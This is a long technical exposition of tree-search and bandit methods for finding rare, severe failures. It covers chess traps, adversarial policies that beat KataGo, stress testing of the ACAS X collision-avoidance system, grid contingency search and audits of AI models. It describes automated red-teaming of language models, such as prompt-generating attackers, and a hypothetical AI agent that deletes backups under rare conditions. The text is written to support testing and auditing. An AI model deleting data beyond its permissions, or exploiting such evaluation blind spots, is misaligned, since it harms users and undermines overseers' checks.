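Replacing the average with the highest reward found below each node would help only after the search had found the reward of 1. A single reward of 1 among 11,000 visits raises an average by at most about 0.0001, while the maximum would rise to 1 immediately. Until then, the highest reward beyond action 1 is also 0.90, so using the maximum would not help the search find the better reward. In an audit with yes-or-no results, the maximum would also rise to 1 at the first failure, so it would not distinguish a system that fails in half the tests from one that fails in one in a thousand. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style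 Adversarial Search Methods*, studied UCT on artificial game trees and found that averaging means it takes a lot of computation to recover from early poor choices. They thought that other ways of passing results up the tree might work better, but left their design to further study.

### Three repairs and their costs

The first repair that Coquelin and Munos propose is a larger bonus near the root, where a misleading average takes longest to correct. They multiply the bonus at depth d by 1 + k_d, where

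k_d = ((1 + √2)/√2) × ((1 + √2)^(D−d) − 1)

and add a further term that shrinks as visits accumulate. The index is then a true upper bound with high probability, and the regret grows with the depth as 2.41^D, not as a tower of exponentials. But at the first step of a tree of depth 20, the multiplier is about 32 million. Even if one branch paid only zeros and the other only ones, the search would sample both almost evenly for a number of rounds exponential in D.

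The second repair, Flat-UCB, treats every leaf as an arm and gives each node the highest index among the leaves below it. It doesn't average across leaves, so poor leaves can't lower the index of a good one. The regret stays below a fixed limit however long the search runs, but that limit grows with the number of leaves, and the search must try every leaf at least once. For an audit, this would mean testing every combination of failure mode, subject and style of request at least once.

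The third repair, the Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST), assumes that leaves close together in the tree have similar values. Specifically, all leaves below an optimal node at depth d must have values within some distance δ_d of the best. The upper bound for a node is then the smaller of two quantities:

- the highest upper bound among its branches;
- its average plus δ_d plus a bonus for sampling error.

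Setting every δ_d to zero gives UCT with a slightly different bonus, and setting them all to infinity gives Flat-UCB. Between these extremes, the algorithm can abandon a poor branch without checking all its leaves.

Coquelin and Munos tested UCT, Flat-UCB and BAST on a curve with a broad hump that reaches 0.9 and a narrow peak that reaches 1. They divided the range into 2¹⁷ intervals, one per leaf, and ran ten million rounds in each of 20 simulations. UCT got stuck on the hump. Flat-UCB lost an average of 0.23 per round compared with always choosing the peak. BAST did better than both when its smoothness setting matched the steepest slope of the curve, and better still with a somewhat lower setting.

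The drawback of BAST is that someone has to know how smooth the tree is. In the constructed tree, the leaf with reward 1 sits beside one with reward 0, so no δ_d below 1 is valid and BAST has no advantage over Flat-UCB. Dorard and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search*, also point out that BAST's regret bound depends on gaps between values that the algorithm does not know. Their own method treats each complete path as one arm. It also relies on a smoothness assumption, that paths with many nodes in common tend to have similar rewards, so testing one path gives information about its neighbours.

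A more recent proposal, *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024), starts a search at every node and divides the effort among these searches according to weights. Its example is a binary tree of depth 100 with one solution at the bottom and 1,000 marked nodes halfway down, one of which leads to the solution. Searching without using the marks takes up to about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Finding the marked nodes first and then searching below each takes about 1,001 × 2⁵¹ steps, more than 500 billion times fewer. An auditor would need comparable marks, such as a successful bypass of one safeguard. The guaranteed speedup also shrinks when the weights are spread over many misleading nodes.

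### Traps in chess

The constructed tree is an extreme case, but chess has positions that cause similar trouble. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k search trap as the position after a bad move that gives the opponent a guaranteed win within k of the opponent's moves. They examined 200 grandmaster games at several points. After 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12% of the positions.

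They then let UCT search as many nodes as minimax needs to find the trap. Minimax is an exhaustive search that assumes best play by both sides. UCT should have valued the trap moves close to −1, which means a certain loss. In one position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its own preferred move at −0.056, so the two looked almost equally good.

More samples did not solve the problem. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and allowed it ten times the nodes that minimax needed. It recognised level-3 traps but still valued level-5 traps above −0.15, and it found the win in level-7 traps in only some runs. The search went too deep in the wrong places. With a level-7 trap, nearly 95% of its rounds went below the level of the win. Most replies to the trap move are harmless, and their results dilute the effect of the one that wins.

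Better evaluation of positions helped UCT, but it still played far below the standard of chess programs. In the 2012 paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced random playouts with the evaluation formula of an established program, GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 rounds per move, this version was only about as strong as a minimax search two moves deep. They also found at least one "soft trap", in which the opponent gains a large advantage without a forced win, in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. Go has few sudden endings of this kind because players win by surrounding territory, which may help explain why UCT did so well at it.

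### Losing positions in KataGo

Go programs still have failure modes that their own search misses. KataGo, a strong open-source program, combines a neural network with an AlphaZero-style tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

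The adversary builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds and captures KataGo's ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high even many moves after its position has become hopeless. More search helps, but slowly, and KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million nodes ("visits") per move.

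This differs from the constructed tree, where every reward is accurate and the only problem is how the rounds are divided. KataGo's network evaluates the ring-shaped groups wrongly, and the search uses those evaluations to choose which lines to examine. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on these attacks, suggests that the network may rate the crucial lines so low that the search finds the loss only with an extremely large number of visits. This is a conjecture, but it fits the slow improvement.

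Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from hand-written examples of the attack. The second was to run nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to defend itself. The third was to train a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three resulting programs.

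| Repair | Games lost to a new adversary | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did stop the attacks that the programs had trained against. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time when it had enough search. But its training did not carry over to small variations in the shape of the surrounded group, which a human player can handle easily. Another adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence had made some attacks harder.

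A network that mixes the two designs also gave partial protection. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that it significantly reduced the success rate of the cyclic attack, which had averaged about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the network as more robust but still vulnerable.

Because the vulnerability appeared in both types of network, they consider training by self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may seldom meet positions that an equally strong player would avoid. An audit that draws its tests from ordinary use could have the same gap. In the nine-round procedure, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, which is also relevant to auditors.

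### Rare and severe failures in an audit

A broad category of tests can look harmless for the same reason that the main path does in the constructed tree. Suppose an AI system deletes backups when it runs a scheduled job with administrator rights on a nearly full disk, but otherwise handles files correctly. Nearly all tests of file handling pass, so the average for the category gives little reason to look further. If extra confirmation steps make the system safer in most situations close to the dangerous one, results will improve as the tests get closer to it. Near-miss signals, which measure how close a passing test came to a failure, can help only if they rise as tests approach the dangerous situation.

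Such omissions do more harm when the missed failures are severe. Suppose category A fails in 20% of cases and each failure does 1 unit of harm, while category B fails in 0.5% of cases and each failure does 1,000 units. The expected harm per case is then 25 times as high for B (5 units) as for A (0.2 units). Yet the probability that 100 tests of B show no failures is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 598 tests.

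Dividing B into smaller categories does not solve this by itself. B's failures might all come from one of 20 kinds of request, which fails 10% of the time. If the team spreads 100 tests evenly over the 20 kinds, each gets five, and the dangerous kind passes all five with probability 0.59. Dividing B helps only if the team has some reason to suspect that kind of request and test it more.

If UCB1 counts all failures equally, it favours A. After 1,000 tests with no failure found in B, it would have run about 866 on A and 134 on B, and there is a 51% chance that 134 tests of B find no failure. The reward could instead equal the harm done, but UCB1 requires rewards between 0 and 1, so all harms must be divided by 1,000. A then averages 0.0002 and B 0.005, a difference of 0.0048, while the bonus after 500 tests of each is still 0.17. Keeping the original units and multiplying the bonus by 1,000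 gives the same allocation. Because the bonus is so much larger than the difference in averages, UCB1 divides the tests almost evenly, with about 514 for B and 486 for A. B gets about half the tests because there are only two categories, and with ten it would get about 100.

The team could instead use the original harms and leave the bonus unchanged, but that bonus is far too small for rewards of 1,000, and the result depends on luck. Until B fails, the team tests it as rarely as before. If B fails on its fiftieth test, its average jumps to 20, far above any index A can reach, and the team spends all the remaining tests on B. Orseau and Munos note the same sensitivity to scale in the constructed tree. If the early exits gave rewards of 19, 18, 17 and so on, with the bonus unchanged, the division by D⁴ would disappear from the recursion and the original double-exponential result would follow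 directly.

A third option is to calculate UCB1's index from failure rates and then multiply each category's index by the harm of its failures. Category A would get one test and category B the other 999, reducing the chance of missing B's failures to 0.7%. The allocation would be the same if B never failed, because it depends almost entirely on the harm the team assigned to each category before testing. If the team assigned a harm of 1,000 to ten categories, each would get about 100 tests, and a category with a failure rate of 0.5% would again have a 61% chance of passing them all.

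## How UCT was used to find failures in aircraft collision avoidance

UCT has helped engineers find rare and severe failures in aircraft collision avoidance systems. These systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold level. Large airliners have carried a system called TCAS since the 1990s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later developed a successor, ACAS X, and supplied prototypes to outside researchers for testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search of these prototypes for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, estimates that fewer than one in ten such events would be an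 actual collision.

No system can prevent every near collision, because another aircraft can always swerve too late for anyone to respond. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. They call the method adaptive stress testing.

### A simulator controlled through random seeds

Each simulation started with two aircraft on course for a close encounter and ran for up to 50 seconds, in one-second steps. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US air traffic, based on radar data. The pilots' ordinary manoeuvres were random draws from the same model. The simulated pilot obeyed the first instruction from ACAS X after five seconds and any later instruction after three seconds.

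A game program can save a position and return to it, but the FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. Lee and colleagues solved this by choosing the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same manoeuvre from the same situation. To return to a situation, the search restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and each branch is one possible seed for the next second.

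There are far too many seeds to try each one, and a search that always picked a new seed would never return to a node. Progressive widening limits how quickly new branches appear. The search adds a seed at a node only while

number of seeds tried there < k × N^α

where N is the number of visits to the node. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. At that point, each branch has had an average of about six visits. When it is not adding a seed, the search picks the existing one with the highest value of

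average total reward + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that seed. Beyond the tree, each playout continues with random seeds.

This is the UCT formula with c = 100, about 70 times the constant in UCB1. The larger constant suits the scale of these rewards, which include distances. After 2,000 visits to a node, a seed tried six times gets a bonus of about 113.

### A reward with three parts

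The total reward for a run is the sum of these parts:

- a constant R, zero or more, if the run ends in a near mid-air collision;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point;
- ln p for every step before the end, where p is the probability density of that second's random manoeuvres.

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the densities, so a higher sum means a more likely path. One near collision that the search found had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40. If R is zero and distances are in feet, that run scores about −40. An equally likely run scores about −840 if the aircraft pass 800 feet apart and −3,040 if they pass 3,000 feet apart. The search therefore moves toward closer passes until it finds a failure, and then toward more likely failures.

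The miss distance d is the near-miss signal. Without it, Lee and colleagues would give the same large penalty to every run that didn't end in failure. Before the first failure, runs would then differ only in their likelihood, and UCT would favour the most ordinary flights. The miss distance is still an imperfect guide, because two aircraft 110 feet apart, one directly above the other, do not count as a near mid-air collision, but two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude do.

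The search also saves the highest-scoring complete path and its seeds. A failure often occurs in the random part of a run, which the tree does not record, and averaging it with other runs would hide it. Because the simulator is repeatable, engineers can reproduce the failure from the saved seeds. Averages still determine where the search goes next, so they can send it in the wrong direction, as they did in the constructed tree.

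### What the search found

| Search | Starting encounters | Runs from each | Encounters in which it found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

Several of the two-aircraft failures happened because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. When the pilot then began to climb as instructed, the other aircraft was above and the climb led toward it. In other cases the pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived toward an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Most failures had more than one cause.

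With three aircraft, the search found a flaw in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the systems gave them all the same vertical instruction, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds real defects.

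Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none. However, the starting positions were fixed, which made the task harder for random simulation. In a separate evaluation with nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision about once in 5,700 encounters. The setups may have differed in other ways, but random simulation can find failures when it has enough fresh starting positions. Random simulation also does not use the miss distance, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of UCT from the benefit of using the miss distance.

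A later study included a stronger competitor. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length did not match its geometry. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 |
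| Cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling toward the best runs so far | 24 |
| Random simulation | 5 |
| Routes sampled from an existing navigation database | 0 |

The tree search did no better than random simulation for roughly the first 500 runs, which Moss and colleagues attribute partly to a noisy miss distance. After that, it focused on the failures it had already found. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly. The 4,394 failures may therefore represent only a few defects. A team that needs distinct failure modes would have to group the results or reduce the reward for repeating a known failure.

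### Comparing two systems

For the last two searches in the first table, Lee and colleagues extended the method to look for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The reward rises when the first system fails or comes close to failing, and falls when the second does. It also includes the likelihood of both paths.

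This differential search returned the ten best paths from each of the 2,700 starting encounters, or 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, the aircraft had a near mid-air collision when using ACAS X but not when using TCAS. The reverse search found 39 paths with a near mid-air collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X. Lee and colleagues were reassured that this result agreed with earlier random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer.

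The number of paths is weak evidence, because several can come from the same start. The 28 paths came from ten starts, and the 39 came from 22. If each of those 32 starts had been equally likely to expose either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The counts also do not measure how often each system fails in ordinary traffic, because the search seeks failures.

The individual failures were more informative. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other, each with a vertical speed above 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed before the pilots could respond, and its next instructions brought them closer together. TCAS gave no instruction there, and no near collision occurred. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, and Lee and colleagues conclude that this can be a disadvantage when aircraft climb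 or descend quickly. In the reverse search, TCAS sometimes changed its instructions so late that the aircraft crossed in altitude three times.

Lee and colleagues suggest using the differential method for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system has introduced faults. Auditors of an AI model could do the same by searching for requests that the old version handles correctly but the new one does not. They would otherwise spend much of their budget on failures that both versions share.

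### Why the method suited this case

Simulating an encounter takes much less effort than flying one. The two-aircraft search used 200,000 runs, and each differential search used 8.1 million pairs of runs. By contrast, Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in its two major developmental flight tests. The simulator also detects failures immediately by measuring the distance between the aircraft. If a person needed ten minutes to judge each of the 200,000 runs, the work would take about 17 years full-time.

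Generating a language model's answers may be affordable even when judging them is not. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive stress testing to language models that choose actions for a simulated car. They estimated that exploring every prompt variation in 20 driving situations would take 24,000 answers and could cost more than $100. They could score the answers automatically, but an audit that needs human judgement for every answer could afford far fewer.

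The aircraft simulations are also repeatable. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so Chakraborty and colleagues stored five answers for each prompt variation and reused them whenever the search returned to that variation. This makes the search repeatable, but it leaves the model's other possible answers untested. A failure that occurs in 5% of answers has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

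ACAS X did not change during the search. Every run started from the same state, and nothing carried over between runs. An AI system that its developer updates during an audit, or that remembers earlier tests, does not meet these conditions.

The study also differs from the audit described at the start because Lee and colleagues gave every starting encounter the same number of runs. UCT therefore divided the runs within each encounter but not among encounters. An audit team could copy this by giving each failure mode a fixed share of the tests and using UCT only to search within it. That would keep a failure mode from being neglected after a few clean results, though UCT could still miss a dangerous branch inside it.

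### Which AI audits have a near-miss signal

A near-miss signal can save many tests. Suppose an AI agent deletes backups only when five conditions are met together, and each condition has ten possible settings, so that only one of 100,000 combinations is dangerous. If tests give only pass or fail, the team may have to try most of the combinations. If each test also shows how many conditions are met, the team can vary one condition at a time and needs at most 50 tests. Real signals are seldom this precise, but some audits have a useful one.

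| What the audit looks for | Possible near-miss signal |
|---|---|
| Collisions by an AI system that drives a car or robot | Smallest distance to an obstacle |
| Unsafe text | A safety classifier's score for an answer that still passes |
| Unauthorised deletion of files | How far the agent got, such as writing the command but not running it |
| Invented citations | None, if every citation in the answer is real |
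| A wrong answer to a question with one exact solution | Usually none |

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts adaptive stress testing to language models. It trains a second language model to write prompts that draw unsafe text, rather than using tree search. The reward combines a safety classifier's score, between 0 and 1, with a term for how likely the prompt is to occur.

*Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) edits prompts over several rounds to raise the severity score that a judge model gives answers for false or unsupported statements. The later rounds produced more than half of the increase in the average score. The same judge can both guide the editing and evaluate the result, so the search may partly exploit the judge's errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026), by contrast, guides its search for language-model failures with a UCB-style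 rule based on observed failure rates.

Chakraborty and colleagues used disagreement among the five answers as one of their signals. When a model sometimes chooses to accelerate and sometimes to brake in the same situation, it is uncertain and may be close to a mistake. But a model that makes the same dangerous choice five times gets the lowest possible disagreement score, so they also tried a signal based on the simulator's reward for driving fast without crashing. This second signal requires knowing or estimating that reward.

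Chakraborty and colleagues' results give little sign that the search concentrated on the uncertain cases. By one measure of disagreement, about 45% of the prompt variations in the full trees led to more than two different actions. In smaller searches, which covered about a quarter of the variations, the shares were 43% and 45%. They conclude that a partial search can characterise a model about as well as a full one. However, a random quarter of the variations should give about the same share, so these figures do not show an advantage for UCT.

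### Severity, the simulator's model and missing guarantees

The reward in the ACAS X search does not depend on how severe a failure is. A pass at 450 feet counts the same as a collision, and once the search has found either, it looks only for more likely failures. Moss and colleagues were able to add severity to their reward because they could measure the size of each error. Even with such a measure, the team must decide how much weight to give severity relative to likelihood.

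The likelihood of each failure is also only the simulator's estimate. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obey after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor noise or by a pilot who ignores an instruction. They thought some of the sudden manoeuvres it did find were even rarer than their model predicted, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before giving instructions and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, also caution that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a local optimum instead of the best failure overall. Applying the method to a language model would require a model of what users will ask, which may be least accurate for unusual requests.

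The single most likely path to failure may not belong to the most common failure mode. A failure mode with thousands of slightly different paths may occur more often than one with a single, more likely path. An auditor who wants to know which failure mode affects the most users needs the total probability of each mode's paths, which this search does not estimate.

A search that finds no failure does not show that none exists. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Katz and colleagues conclude that stress testing cannot guarantee a system's performance because it does not necessarily cover every scenario. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to cover all outcomes, can give guarantees, but only under stated assumptions. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026)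 draw the same distinction for ship collision avoidance in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, where the method supplies counterexamples but no proof of correctness. Their method replaces tree search with a neural network that learns to steer several other ships toward the one under test.

The ACAS X results became part of the evidence for certification, alongside random simulations and flight tests. Katz and colleagues report that pilots also flew with the system across the United States for nine months. This trial showed that the developers needed to update the logic for traffic warnings. Lee and colleagues' simulator had not included the effect of these warnings.

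## How power grid operators search for dangers not yet found

The search for failures in flight-planning software spent many of its runs on failures it had already found. Power grid operators face a similar problem. They want to know which disturbances, such as the loss of a power line, could make the grid collapse and leave a region or a whole country without electricity for hours. A computer can simulate each disturbance, but there may be more than 100,000, few are dangerous, and the operators have at most some tens of minutes. Once they know that a disturbance is dangerous, they usually take steps to limit its effects, and simulating it again tells them nothing new.

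Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, treated this task as a bandit problem. Earlier work had drawn the disturbances to simulate from a probability distribution that favours those likely to be dangerous. Such a distribution usually favours only a few of the dangerous disturbances, so after a few draws it may be no better than picking at random. Which ones it favours depends on engineering choices that are sometimes arbitrary. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier proposed building several distributions from different choices, and asked which one the operators should draw from next. Each distribution is an arm of the bandit and supplies test cases. In an audit, the arms could be different red-teaming methods, and the dangers would be distinct defects.

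### Counting what has appeared exactly once

The best source for the next draw is the one with the largest missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw shows a danger of a kind not yet seen. The operators cannot observe this probability, but they can estimate it with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War:

estimated missing mass = dangers seen exactly once / number of draws

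This works because a draw would have been a new discovery, given all the others, only if its danger appears nowhere else in the record. The fraction therefore measures how often a draw was new compared with the rest. On average, it equals the missing mass after n − 1 draws, so it overestimates the missing mass after n draws by at most 1/n.

Bubeck and colleagues' algorithm, Good-UCB, adds an exploration bonus to this estimate and draws from the source with the highest index:

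index of source i = (dangers seen exactly once, on source i) / nᵢ + C√(ln(4t) / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of draws from source i, t is the number of the current draw, and C is a constant the user sets. A danger counts as seen once only if no other source has produced it.

Suppose a team has run 90 tests on two categories of failure. The tests have produced 18 failures in category A, all caused by the same defect, and three in category B, each caused by a different defect. The table uses C = 1/2, the value in Bubeck and colleagues' main simulation.

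| Category | Failures / tests | Defects seen exactly once | UCB1 index | Good-UCB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 / 60 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| B | 3 / 30 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

UCB1 chooses A and Good-UCB chooses B. If the failure rates stay at 30% and 10%, UCB1 would run about 870 of 1,000 tests on A and find its one defect about 260 times. If every failure in B keeps coming from a different defect, Good-UCB would run about 905 tests on B and find about 90 defects.

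### Payoffs that fall as dangers are found

Each discovery makes the next one from the same source harder to find. UCB1 assumes a fixed average reward, but here the search itself lowers the reward, whereas the risks at Greece's borders changed on their own. Giving UCB1 zero reward for dangers already found would not fully solve the problem, because its average would still include the early draws, when new dangers were plentiful.

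Bubeck and colleagues illustrate this with seven sources that share no dangers. Each source contains N equally likely items, and the dangerous shares are 51.2%, 25.6%, 12.8%, 6.4%, 3.2%, 1.6% and 0.8%. When k dangers remain undiscovered in a source, a draw finds a new one with probability k/N, so the average wait is N/k draws. Added together, the waits needed to halve the undiscovered dangers come to about N × ln 2, or 0.69N, draws, whatever the starting number.

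With N = 1,000, the first source starts with 512 dangers. After 4,159 draws from it, eight remain unfound, and the next draw has a 0.8% chance of finding one of them. Even if repeats earned zero reward, UCB1's average reward for this source would still be 12%.

If the operators knew how many dangers remained in each source, the best policy would be to draw from the source with the most. To bring every source down to a missing mass of λ, it needs about

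N × Σᵢ ln(qᵢ/λ) draws, summed over the sources with qᵢ > λ

where qᵢ is the share of dangerous items in source i. For λ = 0.8%, the first source needs six halvings, the second five, and so on down to none for the seventh. That makes 21 halvings, or about 14.6N draws. Even sampling must continue until the first source has had its six halvings, and by then it has drawn just as often from each of the others. It therefore needs 42 times 0.69N, or about 29.1N draws.

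The next table shows roughly how many of the 1,016 dangers each method would find with N = 1,000. UCB1 here gets a reward for every danger it finds, including repeats.

| Draws | Best policy | Even sampling | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,079 | 512 | 261 | 463 |
| 14,556 | 960 | 889 | 585 |

UCB1 does well at first because the first source has the most dangers to find. It then keeps drawing from that source long after finding all 512 of its dangers, and sampling evenly overtakes it. The best policy finds more dangers in total than sampling evenly, but its lead also shrinks by the end. However, after 14,556 draws, sampling evenly has still missed 64 dangers in the first source, compared with eight for the best policy.

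An early mistake does less lasting harm here than in an ordinary bandit problem, because the dangers the operators missed are still there to find. Suppose they spend their first 693 draws on the seventh source and find about four dangers, while the first source would have given them 256. If they follow the best policy from then on, the shortfall of 252 shrinks to about 102 after 2,079 draws and to about two after 14,556. Bubeck and colleagues call this the restoring property. With fixed payoffs, the operators would never make up the loss. But operators who must act within minutes may run out of draws before they recover.

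### Guarantees and simulations

Bubeck and colleagues proved that Good-UCB's waiting time approaches that of the best policy as the number of items per source grows and the shares of dangerous items stay fixed. Their guarantees for finite budgets are much weaker. One limits how many fewer dangers Good-UCB is expected to find than the best policy. With seven sources and 1,000 draws, this limit is about 5,450, although 1,000 draws can find at most 1,000 dangers.

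A second guarantee concerns the waiting time and accounts for the restoring property. It allows Good-UCB an extra delay, which must exceed 100 million draws for the guarantee to apply to a target of 0.8% in the seven-source example.

The constant C also differs between theory and practice. The first guarantee uses C = (1 + √2)√3, or about 4.2. For a source that has had 100 of 1,000 draws, this gives a bonus of 1.2, which is larger than any probability, while C = 1/2 gives 0.14. Bubeck and colleagues still considered 1/2 cautious because the index never fell below the true missing mass in their seven-source runs.

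They ran the seven-source example with N set to 128, 500, 1,000 and 10,000. Good-UCB found dangers much faster than even sampling, even at the moderate sizes. The best policy was clearly ahead of Good-UCB, but the gap narrowed as N grew. They show one representative run for each size, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance.

In a harder test, five sources produced random whole numbers with averages of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900, and prime numbers stood in for dangers. The sources overlapped, and some numbers came up much more often than others. Good-UCB again beat sampling every source equally throughout the test, and C = 0.02 seemed to work better than C = 0.1. Bubeck and colleagues attribute the smaller C's advantage to the low share of interesting items, which makes the Good-Turing estimate more accurate than their theorem implies. An auditor looking for rare failures would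 have the same reason to use a small C, but would have to choose it without knowing how rare the failures are. Neither test used data from a power grid.

### Overlapping sources and ambiguous defects

Always drawing from the source with the largest missing mass is optimal only if no two sources share a danger. Bubeck and colleagues give a small counterexample with three dangers, X, Y and Z, and two draws:

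- Source 1 always produces X.
- Source 2 produces X or Y with probability 40% each, and otherwise something harmless.
- Source 3 produces X or Z with probability 40% each, and otherwise something harmless.

The greedy choice is to draw first from source 1, which is certain to find something new. The second draw, from source 2 or 3, then finds a new danger only 40% of the time, so the two draws find 1.4 dangers on average. Drawing from source 2 and then source 3 finds 1.44 on average. Source 1 is a poor use of a draw because the other two sources are likely to find X anyway.

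The loss in this example is small, but overlap is common in red-teaming, where several methods may find the same weakness. The proofs for Good-UCB do not cover overlap. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011), had already left open both overlap and the case where each source contains only a few dangers among a huge number of items.

Auditors of a language model also have to decide which failures share a defect. Grid operators don't have this problem because they work from a list of disturbances and can tell at once whether two draws are the same. If a model invents 30 different citations in 1,000 tests, the Good-Turing estimate is 3% when the auditors treat each one as a separate defect and zero when they treat all 30 as a single defect. Auditors should therefore choose the grouping rule before testing, since it can determine which category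 gets the next test.

### What 1,000 tests can certify

Good-UCB uses the estimate to rank sources, but a team may also want to report it as a measure of the remaining risk. Bubeck and colleagues proved that after n independent draws from one fixed distribution, the missing mass exceeds the estimate by at most

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.16, or 16 percentage points. Even if the estimate is zero, the team can then claim only that the next test has at most a 16% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 255,000 tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses essentially the same bound in its analysis of arbitrary facts.

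When no test has failed, we can put a much tighter bound on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a failure rate of about 3/n, which is why statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a thousand tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications.

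The same calculation shows how little some AI safety tests can establish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. The review also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public test set. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any test set in the review contains. These figures assume roughly independent trials, so a set with many near-identical prompts provides weaker evidence than its size suggests.

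The two bounds differ so much because the Good-Turing margin has to hold for any distribution of defects, including cases where the tests have already found many. When failures are rare, a team can get a tighter bound from the total failure rate, since the missing mass can't be larger than that. If 20 of 1,000 tests fail, a standard calculation puts the total failure rate, and therefore the missing mass, below about 2.9%.

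The team could also freeze its list of known defects and run 1,000 fresh tests. If no test shows a defect outside the list, the rule of three limits the missing mass to 0.3%. This requires a second set of tests that the team can't direct toward the most promising categories, because the bound applies only to the distribution the tests are drawn from.

### Deciding when to stop fuzzing

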